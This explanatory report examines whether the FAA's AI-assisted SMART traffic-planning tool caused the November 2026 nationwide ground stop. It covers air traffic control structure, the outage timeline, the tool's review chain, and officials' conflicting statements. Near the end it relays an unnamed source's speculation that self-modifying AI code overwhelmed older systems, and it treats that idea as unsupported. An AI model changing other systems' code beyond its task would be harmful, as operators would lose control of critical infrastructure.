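# Did the FAA's SMART AI tool cause the November 2026 ground stop?

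## What happened on November 13, 2026?

On the afternoon of Friday, November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, ordered airports across the country to hold departing flights for more than four hours. Radar and radio had become unreliable at many of the FAA's regional control facilities, and the agency did not want to add more air traffic until the connections were steady again. Three days earlier, it had extended SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI-assisted tool for planning traffic, to all of its regional control facilities, and many people suspected that SMART had caused the trouble. Whether it could have depends a good deal on how the FAA divides the work of controlling aircraft and on what connects the parts.

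### How US air traffic control works

Several air traffic control facilities direct an airliner in turn on an ordinary trip. More than 500 airports have a control tower, which directs the flight during takeoff. The tower then hands the flight to an approach control facility (formally a Terminal Radar Approach Control), which guides it away from the airport. Approach control hands it to an en route center for the long middle part of the trip, and the sequence reverses on the way down. The FAA has 22 en route centers, formally Air Route Traffic Control Centers, in places such as Anchorage, Houston and Indianapolis. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager who now teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, estimates that these centers take over above 10,000 feet, as Bohrer and D'Innocenzio report in *Inside the FAA's Communication Breakdown*.

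Each controller in a center works at a radar display and is responsible for one piece of airspace. When a flight nears the edge of that airspace, the controller hands it off to a colleague. Stephen Creamer, who heads the Air Traffic Control Association, a trade group for equipment manufacturers, told Bohrer and D’Innocenzio that the first controller makes sure the aircraft is on the next controller's screen before telling the pilot to switch to that controller's radio frequency. A pilot who switched too early would be talking to someone who could not see the aircraft. If the first controller's radio failed, that controller could not tell the pilot to switch.

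Two automation systems run these screens. En route centers use ERAM (En Route Automation Modernization), and facilities nearer airports use STARS (Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System). Both take in radar reports, match them with flight plans, and draw each aircraft on the display with a label showing its identity, altitude and speed. Controllers also use them to hand off aircraft, including from one facility to another.

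A center covers far more territory than one antenna can reach, so it relies on scattered radar and radio sites. When a controller speaks to a pilot, a telecommunications line carries the voice to a remote transmitter, which broadcasts it by radio. The pilot's answer comes back by the same route. Such lines also carry radar data to the center and the messages that hand off a flight between facilities. The contractor L3Harris runs this network for the FAA, and McCormick ranks it among the largest telecommunications systems in the country. A fault in the network can therefore cut off a controller's radar display or radio contact with pilots even when the radars, radios and ERAM computers are all working.

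The Air Traffic Control System Command Center (the command center) handles traffic flow management, which means planning how many aircraft go where and when so that no airport or stretch of airspace gets more traffic than it can take. Unlike the other facilities, it does not keep individual aircraft apart. SMART is part of traffic flow management.

### What a ground stop is

A ground stop usually applies to a single airport. If the airport cannot accept arrivals at the planned rate, the command center holds flights bound for it at their departure airports so that they don't have to circle in the air, as the flight-status site FlightQueue explains in *Active Ground Stops & Delay Programs*. The command center imposes these stops in collaboration with the affected facilities and industry partners, according to an FAA guide. Flights already in the air continue.

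The FAA has very rarely issued a nationwide ground stop, which holds departures everywhere. *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S.* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) lists only two earlier cases. The first was on September 11, 2001, when the agency also ordered aircraft in flight to land. The second was in January 2023, after the Notice to Air Missions system, which provides safety information to flight crews, went down overnight (FOX Weather, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop, major delays still expected through Thursday*). Flights already under way in January 2023 landed safely. According to the travel site SmarterTravel, the FAA let departures resume at Newark and Atlanta at around 8:15 a.m. and lifted the whole order shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time.

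Despite its similarities to the 2026 failure, the 2023 failure was mainly a problem for aircraft that had not yet taken off, because pilots read the notices before they leave. The November 2026 failure affected the systems controllers use to see and speak to aircraft in flight, and several thousand aircraft were in the air when it began.

### The afternoon and evening

(All times are Eastern.) The technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m., according to *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the FAA's Q&A page on the incident. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at a briefing that evening that radar data and communication with airplanes had become inconsistent. The gaps were intermittent, and the FAA never lost radar or radio completely, as Ryan (2026) notes in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

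McCormick called this a rolling outage, in which one center has trouble and recovers, and then another has trouble. He thought this especially bad because it is unpredictable. A failure confined to one place is easier to deal with because controllers and airlines know which place to avoid. Newark airport had a failure like that in September, when railroad construction workers cut a backup fiber optic line and the airport temporarily lost its radar communications. The FAA canceled hundreds of flights in and out of Newark, but flights continued elsewhere in the country. R. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, told Bohrer and D'Innocenzio that the November failure was unusual because it was in the communication system and so spread around the country.

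Early reports differed on how many of the FAA's 22 centers had trouble. Duffy's first post on the subject, quoted by Commander (2026) in *FAA issues rare national ground stop due to "extraordinary" circumstance*, referred to an issue at "all" of them, so several news reports that evening gave the number as 22. The FAA's own statement said only "multiple" centers. On Saturday the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told reporters that the instability had affected as many as 17 centers. The agency's written account also gives 17, according to Hanson (2026) in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. That figure is preferable because it comes from the agency that operates the centers, after it had a night to check, whereas Duffy posted while technicians were still looking for the problem. The fault also moved around, so any count in the first hour was probably partly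 a guess.

The ground stop followed within half an hour, though its exact start is uncertain. Ryan puts it at around 3:54 p.m. *Air Pain*, by Rush, Struett and Miller of the Chicago Sun-Times, puts it at around 3:36 p.m. Eastern (2:36 p.m. in Chicago), only minutes after the first instability. The command center's advisory told all departing traffic to stay on the ground until further notice and said the FAA would handle inbound international flights case by case. It cited "extraordinary circumstances" and safety as the reasons. Soon after 4 p.m. the FAA confirmed to the trade publication The Air Current that the stop was a response to problems with radio frequencies, radar or both. *FAA confirms nationwide groundstop due to widespread ATC frequency issues* (Ostrower, 2026) reported that the command center had no further information on the timing or the cause.

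The order took effect at airports immediately. A passenger on an Alaska Airlines flight from Los Angeles to Washington told Funk (2026), in *Flights halted at airports across US*, that the plane stopped while taxiing to the runway. At Chicago O'Hare, a couple bound for Denver had already boarded when the crew or gate staff told them to get off. They watched workers unload luggage from their plane and others.

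Duffy said more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA issued the order. The FAA held other flights on the ground to keep that number from growing while controllers worked with unreliable equipment. According to Duffy, the flights already in the air landed safely under well-known procedures for such circumstances.

The stop was never total, because the FAA made exceptions for medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement. It also cleared flights within Alaska and within Hawaii, and some international flights leaving US airspace, according to the Associated Press live page that KIRO 7 carried as *The Latest* (2026). By evening, a few international flights were leaving the big hubs on both coasts.

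Departures could resume at 8:15 p.m. The command center's cancellation notice, the FAA's *ATCSCC Advisory* (2026), gives the time of the event as 8:16 p.m. and went out three minutes later. Duffy said the control facilities had their communications back but airlines would need longer to return to normal. Larger charter flights, with 60 to 100 passengers, would get priority over smaller aircraft as traffic restarted.

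Reports of the stop's length differ mainly because its start time is disputed. It lasted four hours and 21 minutes if it ran from 3:54 to 8:15 p.m., and 18 minutes longer if it began at 3:36 p.m. Most accounts give "more than four hours", which is true for either start time. The "nearly 5-hour" in the Sun-Times headline reflects the earlier start, and CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) rounded up to about five hours. By any of these figures, it was the longest such halt since the September 11 attacks, as Hanson notes.

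### The scale of the disruption

The first measurable effect was on flights in the air. Funk reported that the aviation analytics company Cirium had counted 600 diversions by 5:50 p.m., with 496 flights returning to the airport they had left and 104 landing elsewhere. O'Hare, Denver, Dallas Fort Worth and Reagan National in Washington were among the airports that received many of the diverted flights. By 7:05 p.m. Cirium's count had reached at least 827, according to Ryan, who cites the Associated Press. That is a little under a quarter of the more than 3,500 aircraft that Duffy said were aloft. The comparison is rough, since the two numbers come from different sources and may not cover the same flights, but it suggests that most of the aircraft in the air continued to their destinations.

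Far more people were waiting on the ground. Some 11,000 flights, with over 1.5 million passengers, were due to leave US airports after 4 p.m. that day. By 5:30 p.m. Chicago time, O'Hare had 328 cancellations and 847 delays, and Midway, the city's smaller airport, had 30 cancellations and 186 delays, according to city figures that Rush and colleagues cite. JetBlue and Air Canada did not wait for the FAA and had already said they were canceling the rest of their Friday night flights.

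Flight disruptions continued after the order was lifted. An aircraft usually flies to several cities in sequence, so a flight that never leaves on Friday evening also takes away a plane and a crew from Saturday morning. Andrew Charlton, an aviation consultant, made this point to Bohrer and D'Innocenzio and added that long-haul flights make the problem worse. On Saturday Duffy said that air traffic operations had fully resumed, but airlines still canceled thousands of flights that day, as Miller and Williams (2026) reported in *FAA ground stop aftermath cancels thousands of Saturday flights*. The control system was working again, but the airlines' planes were in the wrong places. The FAA expected operations to return to normal by the end of Sunday, according to CBS News' *Travel woes continue for some at Chicago airports after nationwide ground stop* (2026).

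The best total for cancellations is the FAA's own figure of about 12,462, reported by Hanson. The agency cautions that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. The total exceeds the 11,000 or so departures left on Friday's schedule when the stop began, so a good part of it must come from the following days. *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) reported on November 17 that nearly 20,000 flights had been canceled and thousands more delayed. The difference of more than 7,000 cancellations is too large to be rounding. It may come from counting more days or from including flights that airlines would have canceled anyway, which the FAA acknowledges is also a problem with its own total. These accounts give no figure for delays more exact than "thousands."

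## What is SMART, and what does it do?

SMART is planning software that forecasts where too many flights will need the same airspace or runway at the same time, and suggests changes to routes and departure times to spread them out. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of its developer, Air Space Intelligence (ASI), told NPR in October that the tool is for the traffic managers who oversee US airspace as a whole (Ortutay and Funk, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, 2026). SMART works alongside the FAA's existing systems.

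The FAA wanted such a tool because its planners had no shared view of the traffic ahead. Airlines and the FAA often plan from different data and on different timelines, according to the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, so they may not find a problem until a flight is at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. By then, most of the remaining options are bad, such as a long wait or detour. The FAA's own data is also scattered. *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement of the contract with ASI, describes controllers searching numerous screens and spreadsheets for information on weather and airport capacity. Bedford complained at an industry conference in May that no FAA facility could see the entire national airspace in a unified way, according to Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*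 (2026).

### How a recommendation reaches a flight

SMART takes in about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, as Pope reported in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (2026). Some of the data, such as airline schedules and flight paths, shows demand, or how many aircraft are expected to use a stretch of airspace at a given time. The rest concerns capacity, or how many aircraft the airspace or airport can handle. Storms, runway closures and controller shortages all reduce capacity.

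The software runs in the cloud. It predicts air traffic and identifies where demand will exceed capacity. For example, if airlines have scheduled 60 departures in an hour from an airport that can handle 50, ten flights will leave late even if nothing goes wrong. SMART could flag the overload in advance and suggest moving some flights to a quieter time. It updates its forecasts and recommendations as conditions change during the day.

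FAA officials also call such overloads "conflicts", which is confusing because controllers use the same word for two aircraft on course to come too close together. The Star's *FAA taps Air Space Intelligence for AI traffic control tool* (2026) gives an example that could fit either meaning, in which the software predicts that two flights might converge and suggests new routes. A planner might well use such a prediction before takeoff. The FAA states in its fact sheet that controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart in the air.

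A SMART recommendation passes through three offices before it can change a flight. FAA specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the data and send their recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them, according to Pope. The specialists validate the software's recommendations before sending them on, according to the FAA's description as reported in *FAA Outage* (2026), a page tracking the ground stop by the newsletter America 2.0.

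The command center already had ways to act on this kind of advice. According to the FAA's description of the center, its standard measures include ground stops, reroutes and "miles-in-trail", a minimum distance between aircraft following the same path. SMART gives planners an earlier warning that they may need one of these measures, and a specific proposal.

Once a facility accepts a change, controllers carry it out as they would any other, by clearing the aircraft onto its new route. They can change the route again if it turns out badly. Buckendorf told NPR that "the AI does the math" and the human operator decides whether to take the recommendation.

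These human checks would catch some errors more easily than others. A specialist can see at once that a route runs through a thunderstorm, but it is much harder to notice that a traffic forecast built from 200 data streams is somewhat too low, because nobody can redo that calculation by hand in the time available. An undetected forecast error could send too many aircraft into a piece of airspace, giving controllers more work than they expected, or keep aircraft out of it and delay passengers unnecessarily.

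### An example: planning around a storm

Storms are a good example of what SMART could add. The FAA currently blocks off stormy airspace in "large, rectangular boxes", according to a government fact sheet that Ortutay and Funk quote. But storms are often irregular, and aircraft could fly safely through some of the gaps in them.

Suppose a line of thunderstorms 200 miles long and 20 miles wide runs from southwest to northeast across the routes out of Washington. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) The storms cover 4,000 square miles. A box with north-south and east-west sides would need to be about 156 miles on each side to contain them, and would cover about 24,200 square miles. Five-sixths of the blocked airspace would have no storm in it. Pilots could use some of that space, but not all of it, because they have to keep well clear of thunderstorms.

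With the box in place, planners must send flights around it or hold them on the ground until the weather moves. Rerouted flights crowd into the airspace on either side. If that airspace fills up too, the storm will delay flights that were never going near it.

With SMART, planners would start from a forecast of the storm's actual shape. Say there is a wide gap halfway along the line, and a flight leaving Dulles at 5 p.m. would reach it at 5:40. The planners need to know where the gap will be then, whether it will still be open, and how many other flights will be heading for it, because only so many can fit through. SMART would combine the weather forecast with predictions of the flights' paths and, if there was room, propose the route through the gap. The specialists in Washington would check the proposal, the command center would pass it on, and managers at the en route center would then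 decide whether their controllers could handle the traffic.

The gap might still close early. A controller would then have to turn the flight away from the storm, and that detour could be longer than the one around the box. How much SMART helps in bad weather therefore depends on how often its forecasts are right, and the FAA's fact sheet gives no figure for that.

The FAA also expects SMART to help it reopen restricted airspace sooner and manage airport arrivals better. For both tasks, as in the storm example, planners need to know when capacity will return so that flights can be ready to use it.

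### What kind of AI it uses

Little is public about how SMART uses AI. The FAA states in its fact sheet that SMART analyzes schedules, weather and other data "using AI". The September announcement describes an AI-supported engine that combines the data and displays where aircraft are going and where congestion may arise. Officials expected AI and cloud computing to improve predictions of aircraft trajectories, according to FLYING Magazine's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. Neither the FAA's fact sheet nor the Transportation Department's June announcement gives the type of model, the data ASI used to train it, or its error rate.

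Judging by its tasks, SMART seems to combine forecasting and optimization. A forecasting model learns from past records to estimate things such as when a flight will reach a certain point. An optimization program searches possible routes and departure times for a combination that causes little delay. Neither requires a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. ASI may still use one in the product, perhaps to put recommendations into words, and the public descriptions do not rule this out.

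The type of AI affects which failures are likely. In an October letter, House Democrats worried that SMART might "hallucinate" safety information, or make it up and present it as fact. Language models are well known for doing this. A forecasting model can also be badly wrong, but its mistakes would more often be in its estimates, such as an arrival time that is 20 minutes too early.

Another clue to what SMART does is Flyways, an earlier ASI product that Alaska Airlines uses. Michigan Public reported that Flyways makes predictions from traffic, wind and weather and suggests routes, but doesn't decide on them. Buckendorf said in June that the FAA was adopting "commercially proven technology". Alaska's experience is relevant, but the FAA's problem is harder. An airline plans only its own flights and can take a good route whenever it finds one, while the FAA has to consider what happens when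 many airlines want the same route.

### The contract and the rollout

SMART first became public as a project that the FAA was developing quietly. In April 2026, The Air Current reported that Bedford was personally leading it and that the data analysis company Palantir, the French electronics company Thales and ASI were competing for the work. Duffy and Bedford announced SMART that month at a conference in Washington (Daleo, *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*, 2026). In May, a participant in the project said that it was not focused on "safety critical functions" (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, 2026), which fits the planning role that the FAA later described.

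The FAA announced on June 22 that it had chosen ASI, a startup, over its two larger competitors. The 12-year contract is worth $875 million, as Pope reported in *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system* (2026), or nearly $876 million according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. That averages about $73 million a year.

The $875 million contract covers both SMART and Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), as Ryan confirmed in *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software* (2026), though many reports give the full amount as the price of SMART. FMDS replaces a decades-old system and will be the command center's core system. It estimates current and future traffic from flight plans, airline schedules and aircraft positions, and managers will use it to adjust flights when an area becomes congested. The Transportation Department describes SMART as "an enhancement within FMDS"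 that uses its data to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The department did not give a separate price for SMART in its announcement.

The department said the two systems would let the FAA identify delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance", and FLYING Magazine reported that officials envisioned predictions up to six months ahead. Airlines plan their schedules well in advance, so an overcrowded hour at an airport could be visible that early, although nobody can forecast a particular thunderstorm six months ahead. But the version the FAA put into use in September focused at first on same-day delays, according to Daleo.

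Duffy and Bedford unveiled that version on September 21. The FAA began limited operations the same day with flights at three Washington-area airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington International. The controllers' union said it had played no part in the design or testing. Daleo reported that the plan at that point was to expand gradually across the country by 2027.

The expansion came sooner. On November 10, 50 days after the Washington start, the FAA announced that it would use SMART in the airspace of all 22 en route centers, even though more than two dozen lawmakers had asked for a pause. Atlanta was one of the first places to see the effects, according to Hurt (2026). McCormick told Ortutay and Funk that no other country has a working AI tool like SMART, although the European air traffic authority, Eurocontrol, is testing one.

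The FAA's wording, which America 2.0 quotes, was "in the airspace of all 22 centers". News reports often shortened this to say that SMART had gone to all 22 centers, which can suggest that technicians installed new software in each of them that week. The SMART specialists work at a single site and could cover the whole country by analyzing more flights and sending recommendations for more facilities, without installing anything at a center. The wording alone doesn't rule out new equipment or connections at some centers, though the FAA has said that SMART is not connected to ERAM or STARS.

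### Results of the Washington trial

When the FAA announced the expansion, it said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That totals 30 hours and a little under 14,400 gallons.

These are small totals for a seven-week trial. If the count covers all of September 21 to November 10, SMART helped to reroute between three and four flights a day at three airports that together handle more than a thousand a day. A low number is reasonable for a cautious start and does not mean that the recommendations were poor, but the FAA had fairly little experience of acting on them when it expanded the tool nationwide.

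The agency also highlighted a flight from Tampa to Dallas that SMART's recommendations shortened by 42 minutes, more than four times the average saving. The FAA presumably chose it because the saving was unusually large. The direct route between those cities crosses the Gulf of Mexico and its coast, far from Washington, so it is unclear whether this flight was one of the 180, or how it came to be part of a trial centered on the Washington airports.

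A more serious problem is that nobody knows how long the rerouted flights would have taken without SMART. The FAA had to estimate those times, perhaps from the original flight plans. But flights often take less time than planned because controllers offer shortcuts when traffic and weather allow. The command center also rerouted flights around storms long before it had SMART. Some of the 180 flights would probably have received a better route anyway, and for those flights SMART saved less time than the FAA estimated, or none.

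The averages also leave out other flights that SMART may have affected. An aircraft that flies through a gap in a storm takes up space that another might have used, and if the second aircraft has to wait, its delay should count too. Rerouting could also help other flights, because moving one out of a crowded area makes room for the rest. An average over only the rerouted flights cannot show which effect was larger.

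A comparison group would settle much of this. The FAA could run SMART every day but act on its recommendations only on randomly chosen days, then compare delays for all flights at the three airports on days when it did and didn't act. Random selection would spread storms and busy holidays about equally between the two groups in the long run. The trial would have to be long, since the weather varies a lot from day to day and a few reroutes would barely change an airport's average delay. Knowing how many recommendations the specialists and local managers rejected, and why, would also help. A high rejection rate would suggest that the human checks were working but that the software was often wrong or impractical. If the reviewers rejected almost nothing, either the recommendations were very good or the reviewers were not examining them closely.

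Even a well-designed comparison of delays would measure only SMART's efficiency. In October, lawmakers asked the FAA how it had tested the system for safety and trained its staff. Pope noted that the agency did not address those questions in its November 10 update.

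## Why was SMART suspected, and what did Secretary Mullin say?

People suspected SMART mainly because the FAA had extended it nationwide on a Tuesday and the ground stop came that Friday. Within an hour, people on cable news and social media were naming SMART as the cause, according to America 2.0. At 5:37 p.m. the newsletter gave the claim its lowest credibility rating and wrote that the timing was "the whole case for blaming it." Remarks by Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin then kept the idea in the news for several days.

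### How the suspicion spread

About an hour into the stop, the FAA blamed a "temporary telecommunications outage" but did not initially say what had caused it. A cut cable, a faulty router, a bad software update or an attack could each have caused such an outage. America 2.0 noted that a congressional official had told The New York Times that the National Security Council and the Pentagon did not have a clear cause yet either. The SMART rollout was one of the few concrete facts available at that point.

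The FAA later counted 17 centers with problems, and extending SMART may not have required new software at any center. But early reports put the number at 22, the same number as in the SMART announcement, so a reader could easily conclude that the same 22 centers had received new software on Tuesday and broken down on Friday.

The word "automation" may have added to the confusion. CNN reported a recording in which a controller told pilots near Chicago, "We lost all of the frequencies and all of the automation for the handoff". Controllers use "automation" for systems such as ERAM and STARS, but someone who had just read about an AI rollout could think it meant the AI. America 2.0 pointed out that the controller was describing radio and flight-data systems, which serve a different purpose from traffic planning.

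People were already thinking about AI. Microsoft's email service had failed worldwide on Thursday, and the company felt the need to say that AI agents were not responsible. House Democrats had also questioned SMART's reliability a month earlier.

The timing is some evidence that SMART was involved, and it was reasonable to ask about it. The last technical failure to halt departures nationwide was in January 2023, about 1,400 days earlier. If such failures happen at random and about that often, the chance that one will fall in the three days after a particular event is roughly 1 in 470.

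But people singled out the SMART rollout only after the outage, when they looked back for something new, and an agency as large as the FAA is always changing something. To take an invented figure, suppose that the FAA and its contractors make 50 notable changes a year to their systems, at random times. The chance that at least one falls in the three days before an unrelated failure is then about one in three. The dates were a good reason to check SMART, along with everything else that had changed that week, but they could not show which change was responsible, or whether any was.

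Some news outlets reported the timing without claiming that SMART caused the stop. The New York Post, drawing on The Washington Times, reported that the FAA had expanded SMART three days before the stop, and described the tool's 200 data streams. Red Badger (2026), a user of the conservative forum Free Republic, reposted the opening as *FAA launched new AI ‘SMART’ tool* at 8:18 p.m. and filed it under four topics, including "Conspiracy". The reposted paragraphs do not suggest a cause. The headline accurately put the launch "just days before" the ground stop, though many readers will have inferred a connection.

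The Associated Press handled the same fact more carefully. Its story, which ABC News ran as *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), opened with denials by the government and ASI before saying that the timing had raised questions.

In *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, published on the technology site Futurism, Tangermann (2026) called the timing "highly suspicious" and wrote that it had led to widespread speculation that SMART had brought down decades-old networking systems. Tangermann links to another Futurism article for this speculation, and offers no evidence beyond the dates for how a planning tool could have caused the failure.

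### Mullin's first answers

Mullin spoke to reporters at the White House on Friday afternoon, while the ground stop was still in force. *U.S. ground stop* (Young, 2026) was quoting his remarks by 5:11 p.m. Mullin called the problem "just a telecommunication outage as of right now" and said there was no indication yet of "a nefarious attack against us". Asked whether a cyberattack or an AI-related intrusion could have caused it, he answered, "We don't want to get ahead of ourselves," and added, "We're not ruling out anything at this point." He saw no reason to connect the failure with Microsoft's. According to the New York Times coverage that America 2.0 cites, when a reporter asked whether officials knew the cause, Mullin said no and added that he was "not going to make assumptions".

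Accounts differ on what the reporter asked Mullin about AI. By Young's account, the question was about an AI-related intrusion, which suggests hackers using AI to break in. In Raw Story's *‘Are you serious?’ Trump official sparks fury with remark during national emergency* (2026), the reporter asked about an AI-related problem, which could also mean a fault in the FAA's own software. Mullin's answer covered every possibility, including both of these, and did not single out SMART.

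The most widely mocked moment of the afternoon came when Mullin interrupted the reporter who had said "artificial intelligence" to say, "We call it SI around here, remember?" President Trump had issued an executive order replacing the term with "super intelligence" across federal agencies. Malcolm Kenyatta, a vice chair of the Democratic National Committee, replied that he wished somebody in the administration had "regular intelligence". The exchange contains no information about the outage, but it led many people to first see Mullin's remarks as a clip about AI, though he had spoken mostly about telecommunications.

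Some of the coverage also made more definite claims than Mullin did. The summary of 710 WOR's *WH* (2026), a story from the radio company iHeart, states that SMART "is being examined as a possible factor" but does not name anyone who was examining it. Mullin declined to rule out any cause, which does not necessarily mean he had told anyone to investigate SMART, although the FAA would have had good reason to check it anyway.

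Mullin said that day that there was no indication the communications trouble was linked to the new SMART system, according to the Associated Press. By 5:37 p.m., America 2.0 had reported this as his department's position, adding that the department had not ruled out a link.

Mullin took a similar line in a CNN interview that evening. Loving (2026) reported in *Homeland Secretary Assures FAA Crisis Is ‘Not Another 9/11’* at 7:55 p.m., 20 minutes before departures could resume, that Mullin would not rule out either an AI mishap or a cyberattack. "Mishap" is Loving's word, and it suggests a SMART malfunction more than "intrusion" does. Mullin seems to have mainly wanted to calm people down. He said many were comparing the day to September 11, "and that is not the case".

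### How both statements can be true

"No indication of a link" and "not ruling it out" are consistent, because officials have found no evidence of a link so far but have not yet excluded one. Early in an investigation, that is true of almost any possible cause. Some viewers took the second statement as a retreat from the first.

Suppose an engineer has to read the network logs from 17 centers and has finished three. If nothing in those three points to SMART, the engineer can truthfully report no indication that it was involved, but can't rule it out with 14 centers' logs still unread. If those logs also show nothing, the engineer would still report "no indication", but with much stronger evidence.

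Mullin spoke less than two hours into the failure, while technicians were still trying to restore service, so "no indication" was only weak evidence that SMART had not caused it. "Not ruling out anything" was no evidence that SMART was the cause, since Mullin would presumably have given the same answer about a cut cable.

Mullin's department, Homeland Security, does not run air traffic control. Its task that afternoon was to find out whether somebody had attacked the system, and it depended on the FAA and the Transportation Department for technical details. Mullin was well placed to know whether the government had signs of an attack, but much less so to know what was happening inside a router.

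Officials left the question open only briefly. By 9:58 p.m., Ryan was reporting that the FAA had ruled out SMART as the cause.

### The evening briefing

Mullin and Duffy appeared together in the White House briefing room after the ground stop ended. ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026) has an entry at 8:35 p.m. in which Mullin says there was no cyberattack. In another, at 8:52 p.m., a reporter had asked whether the administration could be 100 percent sure of that. "There's nothing completely certain right now," Mullin replied, and then, "It doesn't appear that way." He said the failure appeared to be "mechanically driven" but that officials were still looking and would not rule an attack out. (The times are those of ABC's entries, so he may have spoken a few minutes earlier.)

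Mullin drew the most attention when he said that Duffy and the FAA had been "putting patches into the system", along with new equipment and new technology, and that "it was overwhelming the older system." Raw Story's *'Wasn't supposed to tell the truth'* (2026) reported that the remark fueled questions about whether SMART had played a role.

People suspected SMART because it was the new FAA technology they had just been reading about, and Mullin, a cabinet secretary, blamed new technology. But he did not mention AI or SMART in the remark, and his description fits SMART rather poorly. A patch is a small update that fixes a flaw in software already in use, and "equipment" usually means hardware, whereas SMART is a cloud-based planning tool. An upgrade to a telecommunications network would naturally include both patches and new equipment. Mullin may have been wrong about the patches, since he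 was passing on what other people had told him.

Duffy gave a different explanation at the same briefing, blaming "old switches, old routers" and copper lines from the 1980s. He asked Congress for $50 billion in emergency funding to replace them. He said that none of the new equipment the FAA had already installed "went down."

The two accounts could both be true, because new equipment can keep working while it sends an old network more data than that network can handle. Duffy would then be right that the new equipment stayed up, and Mullin would be right that it had overwhelmed the old. But the accounts support different conclusions. If the old equipment failed because of its age, the answer is to replace it quickly, but if it failed because new equipment was connected to it, the FAA also has to explain how it tests and schedules its upgrades.

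### Duffy's apparent nudge

According to Raw Story, when Mullin said that new equipment was overwhelming the system, Duffy "suddenly snapped to attention", appeared to nudge Mullin, and then looked down, shook his head and grimaced. Some people concluded that Mullin had accidentally revealed the truth and that Duffy was trying to stop him. The strongest version of this claim was that SMART had caused the outage and the administration was covering it up.

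Video of the briefing can show when Duffy moved, which words came just before, and perhaps whether he touched Mullin. The close timing makes it likely that Duffy was reacting to the remark. But video cannot show why he disliked the remark or whether it was true. Even a deliberate nudge would show only that Duffy wanted Mullin to stop.

Duffy had several possible reasons to want that, most of them unrelated to AI, and any of them could explain a grimace. A colleague from another department was guessing on live television at a cause that was still under investigation. The guess also hurt Duffy's request for $50 billion to buy new equipment, because it blamed new equipment for the breakdown. And it put the blame partly on Duffy's own department, because Mullin had named Duffy and the FAA as the people installing the patches.

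Later events also count against a cover-up, at least of what Mullin actually said. On Saturday Duffy told reporters that a contractor updating a router at a remote site had introduced instability into the network. He was publicly describing a system change that went wrong, less than a day after the supposed attempt to hide one. He blamed a contractor, however, whereas Mullin had blamed Duffy and the FAA, so self-protection remains a plausible motive. Mullin was not silenced either; Raw Story noted that he later spoke of new security patches overwhelming the older system's routers.

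None of this rules out the possibility that someone concealed something about SMART. A person who believed in a cover-up could say that the router story was part of it, but they would need more evidence than a gesture at a press briefing, such as network logs, internal messages or testimony from the technicians who restored service.

### Mullin's later interviews

On Sunday, November 15, the Fox News host Peter Doocy asked Mullin whether a hacker or a foreign government could have flooded the routers. "I don't believe in coincidences until I'm proven wrong," Mullin said. "And right now, I'm being proved wrong." He said sabotage was "possibly" the cause, but that it appeared "with 98 percent certainty" that the trouble came from a 50-year-old system (Francis, 2026, *Trump Goon Serves Up Dizzying Word Salad on Flight Chaos*).

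His department posted a video clip on X the same day with a slightly different explanation. In the transcript in Semblen's *A second read* (2026), Mullin blames technology "trying to work with 50-year-old technology". This combines his Friday remark with Duffy's position, because it faults the old system but says it fails when newer technology has to work with it. He called for building a completely new system alongside the old one and then switching the old one off.

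The AI theory came up again on Monday evening, after JPMorgan Chase's systems had failed for hours, disrupting other banks' transactions with Chase, and United Airlines had also had an outage. The Fox News host Sean Hannity asked whether people were right to be suspicious of AI after the ground stop and the other failures. Mullin said he had talked to "one guy in the tech industry", who did not want to be named and was not Elon Musk. The man's theory was that programs able to write code and repair themselves were making changes faster than older systems could handle. Mullin compared this to a change order on a house, where altering one thing forces changes to everything else, and said, "That kind of makes sense to me."

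News reports differed on whose opinion this was. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, quotes Mullin as telling Hannity, "I believe that it's the SI." Tangermann's longer quotation has "He said" before those words, which makes the belief the unnamed man's. Mullin did find the theory plausible, so Lichtenberg's version is not far off, but it makes a secondhand guess sound like the homeland security secretary's own independent conclusion. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated", which does not fit well with the idea that AI was behind them all.

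The conservative site Townhall linked the theory to SMART in an article republished as WCBM's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026). Townhall called the explanation "especially convincing" because the FAA had expanded SMART three days before the ground stop. But the theory is about software that writes code and repairs itself, and nothing in the FAA's description of SMART involves rewriting other programs. The article also says that the evidence on the whole series of outages points more to coincidence than to a common cause.

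Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a critic of AI, thought the interview was a turning point. Marcus, who had been stuck in Newark for almost 48 hours, partly because of the ground stop, told Lichtenberg that he had "the same intuition as Mullin's contact" and doubted that anyone had fully investigated the outages. He suggested that outside researchers might learn more from public logs. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was less impressed and asked, "How about we get some facts before just saying stuff?" Lieu added that the outages might come from AI, ordinary software bugs or old equipment.

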